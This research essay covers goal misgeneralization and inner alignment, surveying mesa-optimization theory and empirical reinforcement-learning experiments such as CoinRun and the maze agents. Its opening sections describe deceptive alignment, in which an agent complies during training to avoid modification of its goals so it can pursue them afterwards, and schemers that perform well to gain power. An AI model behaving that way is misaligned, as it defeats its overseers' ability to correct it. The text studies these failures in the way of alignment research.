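The paper describes two other kinds of pseudo-alignment. In *approximate alignment*, the mesa-objective is roughly the base objective, with some error because the model can't represent the base objective exactly. In *suboptimality alignment*, the model behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists might clean because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt.

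*Deceptive alignment* is a special case of instrumental alignment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that values reaching corner B of a small grid, while the base objective is to reach corner A. It plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. This strategy requires an agent that cares about later rounds, knows that training is selecting it for something, and expects the threat of modification to end, whereas the sweeping robot needs none of that knowledge.

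*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes a related distinction between "kludges" and "schemers", using a newer causal graph of how a pattern of thinking gets selected in training and then influences what an AI does in use. Kludges pursue, for their own sake, a set of proxies tuned to the training environment, while schemers perform well in training to gain power for other ends. The two can behave identically in training, but the post predicts that a kludge would be much less likely to carry out unprecedented strategies competently in new conditions. It also notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which may shape an AI's motivations more than selection does.

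### Why training might favour proxies

One reason to expect proxies is *unidentifiability*, the underspecification problem applied to goals. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if many objectives fit the training environment equally well, most mesa-optimizers that perform well will be pseudo-aligned, because there is a pseudo-aligned one for every objective that training can't distinguish from the right one.

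Their button-and-lamp example shows that this can happen even when the training data show what is being rewarded. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A model that values button presses and a model that values lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives only after the ten-second delay, which shows that it comes from the lamp and not the press. But both models already behave perfectly, so training that scores only their behaviour can't use the timing to favour one over the other.

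Developers could train part of the system to predict the reward and attach a search procedure that they write themselves. If the predictor credited the button with the reward, it would predict the reward at the wrong time, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this remedy but note that training would still not fully determine the predictor's answers in unfamiliar situations.

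The step from "many" to "most" is weaker than it looks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) criticises a similar argument about scheming. The number of possible goals is little help in predicting which goal a model will have unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Countless rules fit a set of cow photographs but fail on the next photograph from the same farm, yet trained networks usually classify it correctly. Their inductive bias determines which rule they learn, though it isn't always the intended one, as the example of the stars and moons shows. A model's behaviour also provides some evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an observer can't uniquely identify an AI's beliefs and future behaviour, but can narrow them down to a range.

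Another reason is *pre-computation*. A model that valued only the base objective would have to work out which option served it every time it acted. A model that values a good proxy can skip this step and use the computation to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the extra work with a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and who must work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They expect proxies to save more computation in more complex environments. A penalty on slow models might discourage internal search, but it could also push models that do search towards proxies.

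But a model can use proxies without valuing them. Chess players count pieces and will still give up a queen to win. Hubinger and colleagues posted a version of this argument online as *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019). In a comment on that post, Rohin Shah, who later led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued that pressure towards easily computed proxies is also pressure towards simple heuristics. It therefore makes mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, though more likely to be pseudo-aligned if they do. Hubinger agreed that this was generally true, with exceptions. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether such pressure makes proxy-aligned models more common overall.

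Proxies may also have *shorter descriptions* than the base objective, and training tends to favour simple models. There are more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones, so some pseudo-aligned objectives are probably simpler than the base objective. The difference in description length should be largest when the model's inputs reveal little about the base objective. For example, early humans could perceive food and pain but not DNA, so an innate desire to spread DNA would have required an innate theory of what DNA is.

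This also depends heavily on inductive biases that nobody understands well. Hubinger told AXRP that search is probably simple for a neural network to learn, but he had no strong results to show it. The DNA example may also not apply to AI. Training text contains a lot of information about what people want, so a model's inputs may describe the intended goal quite well. That makes the goal easier to represent, but it doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it.

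Developers can also add training situations that separate the objectives, such as mazes with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this for complicated goals. If an objective takes *n* bits to describe, up to 2ⁿ − 1 other objectives have shorter descriptions, and each of them would have to fail somewhere in training. This could take far fewer than 2ⁿ situations, since a single maze with a blue door counts against every objective that depends on red. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining alternatives, about *n* would be enough, but situations that informative are hard to find.

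Finally, a model may learn to pursue a proxy before the intended goal because the proxy requires less knowledge. A robot that pursues sweeping only needs to know how its movements lead to sweeping, while one that pursues cleanliness through sweeping also needs to know how sweeping leads to cleanliness. Because training improves a model in small steps, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to become good at pursuing proxies before it becomes robustly aligned, if it ever does. On its own, this argument doesn't show that the model would keep pursuing the proxy.

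### The analogy with evolution

Human desires are the usual real-world example of proxy goals. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and the base objective is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which measures how an individual affects the transmission of its genes through its own reproduction and that of its relatives. People are mesa-optimizers because their brains can search through plans. But they plan for food and company rather than for the frequency of their genes, and some plan to avoid having children.

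Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the idea in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, and a squirrel that hoarded them as part of a plan to reproduce would need a far more sophisticated brain. Similarly, a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition, and worked almost as well until people could manufacture sweets. These examples support the pre-computation argument. But the squirrel case also supports Shah's comment, because hoarding by instinct is a heuristic rather than the result of a search, and so is a poor example of a mesa-objective.

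Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison between evolution and AI training an "evocative analogy" in a footnote and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope objects that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It shaped genes, which shaped brains and their reward circuitry, and each person then learned values over a lifetime. Training adjusts an AI's parameters directly, so Pope thinks a person's lifetime of learning is the better comparison. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have valued it, and selection couldn't favour those who did.

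The problem remains in Pope's preferred comparison, because people's values differ from the signal that trained them. People don't just pursue whatever activates their reward circuitry, and most would refuse to press a button that maximised that activation but killed a relative. Pope argues that their values are still connected in an understandable way to what they found rewarding, as when someone who grew up loving dogs wants a future with dogs in it.

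In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope adds that modern humans are the product of a new training run in a different environment, not ancestral humans moved from training into use, because they learn in the modern world from birth. By contrast, a proxy-aligned robot is the same robot before and after it finds the potted plant.

Natural selection's supposed objective is uncertain, and much less definite than a loss function. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) calls the idea that organisms look designed to maximise inclusive fitness an "incredibly useful approximation". Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, defend the idea as a practical framework but accept that it is hard to establish in a fully general model. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) questions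 whether selection reliably produces such organisms, since the result depends on factors such as how stable the environment is.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, also has far more room than natural selection to store what it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. They conclude that AIs will acquire different drives from ours, but they don't conclude that these will be the intended ones. Even so, the difference weakens any inference from human evolution that AIs will learn short, simple proxies.

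The evolution argument still shows only that a process that selects by one criterion can produce a system with a different goal. Even *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) accepts this claim, and credits Hubinger and colleagues with stating it in that weak form. One species is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, or how far an AI's goals would stray.

### A proxy can rest on a real cause

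Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it has no direct causal explanation. The sweeping robot's proxy is not spurious in this sense, because sweeping a dusty floor causes it to be clean. The robot that values dust in the vacuum cleaner relies on a causal link in the other direction, since cleaning the floor fills the vacuum cleaner. Only the warm motor fits the classical pattern, because the warmth and the cleaning have a common cause. The red doors come close, since redness and doors go together only because somebody built the mazes that way.

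The stability definition applies less clearly. Arjovsky and colleagues might call the link between sweeping and cleanliness spurious if the robot can put dust back in some homes. But each sweep still cleans the floor in those homes. The problem is that the robot also puts dust back, because its search found that doing so leads to more sweeping.

A classifier can't change which photographs it receives, so a shortcut stays harmless until something else changes the data. An agent that pursues a proxy can itself create conditions in which achieving the proxy no longer achieves the intended goal, and a better planner will find more ways to do this. Checking that a relationship is causal is therefore less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier. For example, invariant risk minimization looks for relationships that hold in every training environment. If a cleaning robot trained only in homes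 where sweeping cleaned the floor, the method could easily keep the relationship between sweeping and a clean floor.

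## Agents that competently pursued the wrong target

Researchers have trained video-game agents that fail much like the robot in the thought experiment that scatters dust so that it can sweep again. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave their agents a correct reward and then changed the levels after training. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong target.

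The agents were neural networks that received the game as a grid of pixels and trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels. To show anything about goals, the researchers needed agents whose skills carried over to new levels. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves would have failed in a new level, which would be a capability failure.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When it was placed at random instead, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

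An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a count of coins can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage need not mean that it was aiming for coins, because an agent that avoids monsters and lava survives longer and so hits more coins by accident. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, but the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

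Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a better control, comparing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible. The agent collected almost exactly as much reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have had a little influence in their version.

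When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it far less often, and more randomisation reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level. The original 100,000 levels varied only in their scenery and obstacles, which gave the agent no reason to look for the coin.

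### The corner and the colour

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved it afterwards, the mouse still went to that corner.

They then trained new agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around the corner, using larger and larger regions. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this "somewhat surprising", because the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact location. Presumably heading there still worked well, since the mouse would end up near the cheese and lose only a few steps. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level may lose the whole reward, which could explain why so few altered levels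 were enough in CoinRun.

In another version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn a fixed location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102), not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It had apparently learned to seek colour rather than shape.

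Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined that result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original software shrank the picture before the agent saw it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this, simplified the maze, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the vanishing lines did not fully explain that preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line.

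The likely reason is how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line through either the red or the green values. If it uses the red values, it barely detects a green line and goes to the yellow gem. If it uses the green values, it can detect both objects, and its choice may then depend on shape. Which values an agent used seemed arbitrary and changed with the random seed. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so other factors also affected that preference.

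In one experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, with only the random seed varying between them. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone testing only a few agents would probably have missed it.

In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. In new mazes, the agents tended to choose objects that shared the target's shape over those that shared its colour. So the preference for colour over shape found in one set-up is not a general rule for such agents.

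The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating, and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs. Training had rewarded an agent only for reaching its current target, so the reward did not require its choices between other objects to be consistent.

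Most of these agents trained on one target and then on another, and they often kept what they had learned first. An agent might still favour the shape of its first target after training on the second, even though that shape no longer earned any reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new feature. The unintended target here came from an earlier stage of training, a cause that CoinRun doesn't illustrate. However, Brown and Young ran each training sequence with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual agents could have turned out differently with another seed.

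### Too many keys

The wrong target can also be something the agent needs. In the keys-and-chests game, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Each key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that collects keys and opens chests it runs into will do very well. If a test maze has 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

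Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure in which nobody changed the rules or the map. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, and a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout. In a test of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem because the agent then had some experience without monsters.

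In another of their games, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent kept learning throughout. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered.

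### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues designed the monster and tree examples to go wrong, but they found another case in an agent that other researchers had built. That agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see the reward it had just received. In training it often shared the world with an "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

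The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and collected one penalty after another, ending up with a far worse score than an agent that moved at random. It still found its way around the obstacles perfectly well. (When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it just got stuck, which is a capability failure.)

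The agent had access to the penalties, but it may not have learned to respond to them by abandoning its guide. An agent that follows an expert is seldom penalised for it, so training would have given it little practice at doing this.

Shah and colleagues produced a milder version of the same behaviour in a language model without any further training. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every example had exactly two unknown letters, and the computer asked for the value of each before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after being told. The instructions at the top of the prompt allowed for expressions with no unknowns, but the examples all fitted the rule "ask at least one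 question first".

These targets went along with the reward for different reasons:

| Setting | What the system pursued | Why it worked in training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The right-hand end | The designers put the coin there |
| Maze with cheese | The top right corner | The designers put the cheese there |
| Maze with a line | Often, something yellow | The target was yellow |
| Keys and chests | Keys | A key opens a chest |
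| Monsters and apples | Shields | A shield prevents a penalty |
| Coloured spheres | The other player's path | The other player knew the order |
| Arithmetic | An answer to a question | Every example had unknowns |

The end of the level and the corner coincided with reward only because of how the designers built the levels. Moving right did bring the agent to the coin every time, but the coin lay in that direction only because of that design. Keys and shields, by contrast, cause reward or prevent its loss however the level is arranged, until the agent has enough of them. The partner's path is useful information as long as the partner is right, and answers to questions are useful as long as something is unknown.

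This affects how a designer can fix the problem. An agent can learn to ignore the end of the level without performing any worse, but an agent that ignored keys would never open a chest, so it has to learn when to stop collecting them. Similarly, a model that classifies reviews needs to use the word "not" but can't rely on it alone.

### What was inside the agents

All of this evidence comes from behaviour, which more than one goal might explain. The CoinRun agent behaved as if it was going to the end of the level, but perhaps it was heading for the wall.

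Langosco and colleagues tested that possibility and found that two parts of the same agent had learned different things. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the remaining reward. Training makes the actor favour actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The researchers showed the critic 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

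Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor following those predictions should have stopped there or turned back, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. A designer who examined only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

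None of these experiments shows that an agent searched through plans and ranked them by how far right they led, as proxy alignment in Hubinger's sense would require. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate this. A network that had only learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles would behave in much the same way.

The CoinRun agent may not even have tracked where the coin was. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to a better-trained one whenever it was unsure what to do. They hoped it would ask for help when it met a coin in an unfamiliar place, but it rarely did. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better.

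To find out why, the researchers trained a separate program to decide when to call for help. One version received the game's image. It asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version received only the signals inside the original agent's network. It asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

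I would put it more weakly.

The second program may have missed a faint trace of the coin, or not used it because ledges were such a good guide. Still, the result fits with the critic's lack of response to coins. It also contrasts with the image classifiers that did well after researchers retrained only their last layer, because those classifiers had encoded the intended feature but not used it properly. If the CoinRun agent never encoded the coin, retraining only its last layer could not recover that feature.

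In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not learned to seek the corner *instead of* the cheese. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the split or near the corner. Three such distances were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

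About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To check that the agent used them, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer was often enough to steer the agent towards a chosen spot, though not to every part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively, so the network probably also represented its position in other ways.

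These experiments are better evidence than a heatmap would be because they measured the effect of changing the network. They show that the network had learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and that the balance between the two depended on the maze. The difference from CoinRun probably comes from the training levels. A mouse whose cheese may be on any of 25 squares has to look for it at some point, while the CoinRun agent never had to look for the coin. The agents that trained with the cheese in a region of only one or four squares did not pursue it elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

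A simpler kind of model can be inspected without searching for channels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of tests that a person can read. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the tree worked well enough for that layout but clearly had not learned the general task of finding the goal. Few tasks are small enough for such a tree to be readable.

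### Looking for the levels that matter

Moving the coin in a few training levels works, but someone has to think of it first. Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that doesn't depend on this foresight. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward, and their proprietary algorithm proposed two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin. After more training based on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The method still requires access to the new kind of level before the agent has to perform in it.

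*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give more weight to unusual levels that are already possible in training but very rare. It classifies levels by how a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, relates to a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*.

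A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* raises the fraction of *C*-distinguishing levels from *α* in training to *β* in later use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when *α* is close to 0 and *β* is close to 1.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops a little short of it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training may end with any policy within *ε* of the best average. The paper's first theorem states that if *α* ≤ *ε*, one of those policies is optimal for the proxy in later use but falls short of the best true return there by more than *βC*. For example, if 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may never correct. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is, because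 that depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

The alternative is to minimise *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there:

regret(*π*, *θ*) = max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*),

where *π* is the policy, *θ* the level and *V* the expected return under the true goal. An adversary picks the mix of levels with the most regret, and training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary. This is *minimax expected regret*. A mouse that always goes to the corner now does very badly, because the adversary will keep giving it mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

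The second theorem states that any policy within *ε* of the best possible result against the adversary is also within *ε* of the best true return at deployment, for any *α* and *β*. In the basic version, the policy can observe which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret on any level. A policy within *ε* of that result therefore has at most *ε* regret on any mix of levels, including the mix at deployment.

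Real training has no perfect adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximate ones in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; the third was a version of keys and chests. In the corner and keys games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. About 1% was enough in the dish game, so the 2% that worked for CoinRun is not a general rule.

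The regret-based methods estimated the agent's regret in each level and replayed the levels where it was highest. In the corner game, all of them led to the right behaviour when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination made small random edits to high-regret levels and computed the best possible return exactly. It worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no levels were distinguishing, there were none to replay, but a version whose edits could move the cheese out of the corner still succeeded.

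Computing the best possible return exactly is feasible in a small maze but seldom elsewhere, so the more practical methods used the best return the agent had ever achieved in a level instead. In keys and chests, an agent that wastes time on surplus keys rarely gets a high return in a level with few chests, so these methods underestimated its regret there. The adversary then failed to choose some of the levels the agent most needed, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

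The approach also relies on the reward being correct in rare levels, because the adversary selects those. This is easy to ensure for a mouse and a piece of cheese. In a more complicated task, designers are most likely to have specified the reward incorrectly for unusual situations, and the adversary would then train the agent on the mistake.

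## When reliance on an unintended feature counts as an unintended goal

It seems natural to say that a maze-running mouse has the wrong goal if it heads for an empty corner instead of the cheese. That description seems less natural for a classifier that labels a husky "wolf" because the dog is standing on snow, even though both learned something that worked in training and failed later. Researchers disagree about whether these are different kinds of failure, mostly because they have different criteria for what counts as a "goal".

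### Three answers

Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" most freely. In an appendix, they write that spurious correlation in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". For the wolf-and-husky classifier, they give "detect wolves" as the intended goal and "detect snow" as the misgeneralized one. They treat the pneumonia and skin-lesion networks the same way, with "detect hospital" and "detect rulers" as the misgeneralized goals.

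There is a good case for this view. Classifiers and agents can both fail because an unintended function scored as well in training as the intended one. The remedies also overlap. More varied training data can help in both cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their method for agents needs a reliable reward in the levels that separate the two goals, much as methods against spurious correlation need reliable labels. Researchers who use two names for one problem may miss useful results.

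Even so, Shah and colleagues don't treat the terms as exact synonyms. They describe goal misgeneralization as one part of the wider problem of robustness, and they exclude systems that simply break down in a new setting.

Langosco and colleagues see a resemblance between the two failures but think the concept of a goal is more definite in reinforcement learning. An agent has to learn both how its environment works, such as which jumps clear a pit, and which outcomes earn reward. The first is roughly a capability and the second a goal, so one can fail when the other doesn't.

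A classifier's only action is its answer, so it is hard to tell a failure of ability from the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues give the example of *adversarial* pictures, which someone has altered very slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The network may have failed to recognise the animal in the picture, or it may be competently using patterns that people don't notice.

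*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* takes a stricter view of what counts as a goal. On this view, a system has an objective of its own only if it searches for options that score well by a standard represented inside it. The view is strict because any behaviour fits *some* objective. For example, a bottle cap is perfect by a standard that awards 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else, but knowing this isn't useful. By contrast, an objective that a system uses to choose its actions should keep guiding them in new situations. The paper notes in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives.

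In a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger reserves the term "inner alignment" for models that search and uses "objective robustness" for the wider problem of objectives that fail to carry over when capabilities do.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) relax the requirement somewhat in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The predictions and goals can be implicit in a network's weights. They consider it an open question how far existing networks plan in this way.

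A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows that a system can learn an internal objective without reinforcement learning. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives one weight each to cost, number of stops and night travel, then picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But every flight she rejected in the training examples had a stop, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce her choices just as well. An assistant with those weights will book her expensive night flights. It learned by imitating labelled choices, as a classifier does, but it ranks flights by an explicit objective that is wrong.

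### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues turn their distinction into a calculation, using a method from Orseau and colleagues (2018). They record the path *τ* that a system takes and compare two explanations of it. The *agent* explanation is that the system was pursuing some reward function. The *device* explanation is that it was following some fixed policy that nobody had optimized for a goal. Since the observer doesn't know which reward function *R* or which device *d* was at work, each explanation averages over the possibilities:

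*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ_R *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ_d *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

*η* is the observer's prior probability for each possibility. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system gets low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

A simplified example shows why a system's behaviour can be more probable if the system has a goal. Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid, each towards the same square. If it is a device that is equally likely to go in any of four directions from each new square, the path has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it is an agent whose goal is equally likely to be any of 50 squares, and each move goes the right way with probability 0.9, the path has a probability of at least 0.9¹⁰ / 50, or about 0.007. The path is about 7,300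 times as probable under the agent explanation because one goal accounts for all ten moves.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of path through a small maze. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
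| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means the agent explanation makes the path about eight million times as probable. In the third row, the device explanation makes the path about 14 times as probable. The method therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost capability, at least in a maze where the researchers already knew the right answers. They acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. They judged the CoinRun agent by watching what it did.

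The comparison doesn't settle whether the snow detector has a goal. Suppose it labels a hundred photographs. It could be maximising a reward for answering "wolf" whenever there is snow, or it could just be answering "wolf" whenever there is snow. Both explanations predict the same hundred answers, so the result depends entirely on their prior probabilities. This may be the best argument for Langosco and colleagues' position. A goal can be a simpler explanation than a list of rules for a long series of different moves through a maze, but a classifier makes no such series of moves.

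Still, the use of reinforcement learning isn't quite the right test for whether a system has an unintended goal. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned by reinforcement to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions in training came with a particular pair of formatting tags. When the researchers added those tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. It based one decision on one misleading cue, just as the snow detector does.

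Capabilities and goals can also be hard to separate in agents that plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that overestimates its chances may choose a bad target, but estimating those chances requires it to understand its own abilities. Better estimates therefore reduce failures of both capabilities and goals.

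Consistent choices are some evidence of a goal, though not enough by themselves. Brown and Young turned their objects' scores, *s*, into the probability that a maze agent would choose *A* over *B*:

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

For each agent, the scores of 24 objects thus summarized the results of 276 pairings. Ideally, a description in terms of goals is this compact. But a snow detector also computes a score for each photograph, and those scores would put any set of photographs in a perfectly consistent order.

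### The case for a goal in the snow detector

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learned function, whether or not it represents a goal internally. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there faster than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a new prompt or training on a few more examples. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

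The researchers call their definition of capability provisional. In choosing examples, they looked for models that visibly kept some clear capabilities and did nearly as well as possible on some "non-trivial" task. The argument that the snow detector has a wrong goal then runs as follows:

1. The intended goal was to tell wolves from huskies.
2. The classifier does this badly on new photographs.
3. It still has the capabilities that the task requires.
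4. Its answers are nearly optimal for another non-trivial task, detecting snow.
5. A system that meets these conditions has an unintended goal.

Each premise is open to objection. Nobody intended this classifier to recognise wolves, because Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. The labels were correct, so we can easily answer this objection by imagining a designer who chose the same photographs without meaning to build a bad classifier. But the case then illustrates how a wrong goal might arise, not a failure that somebody found in practice.

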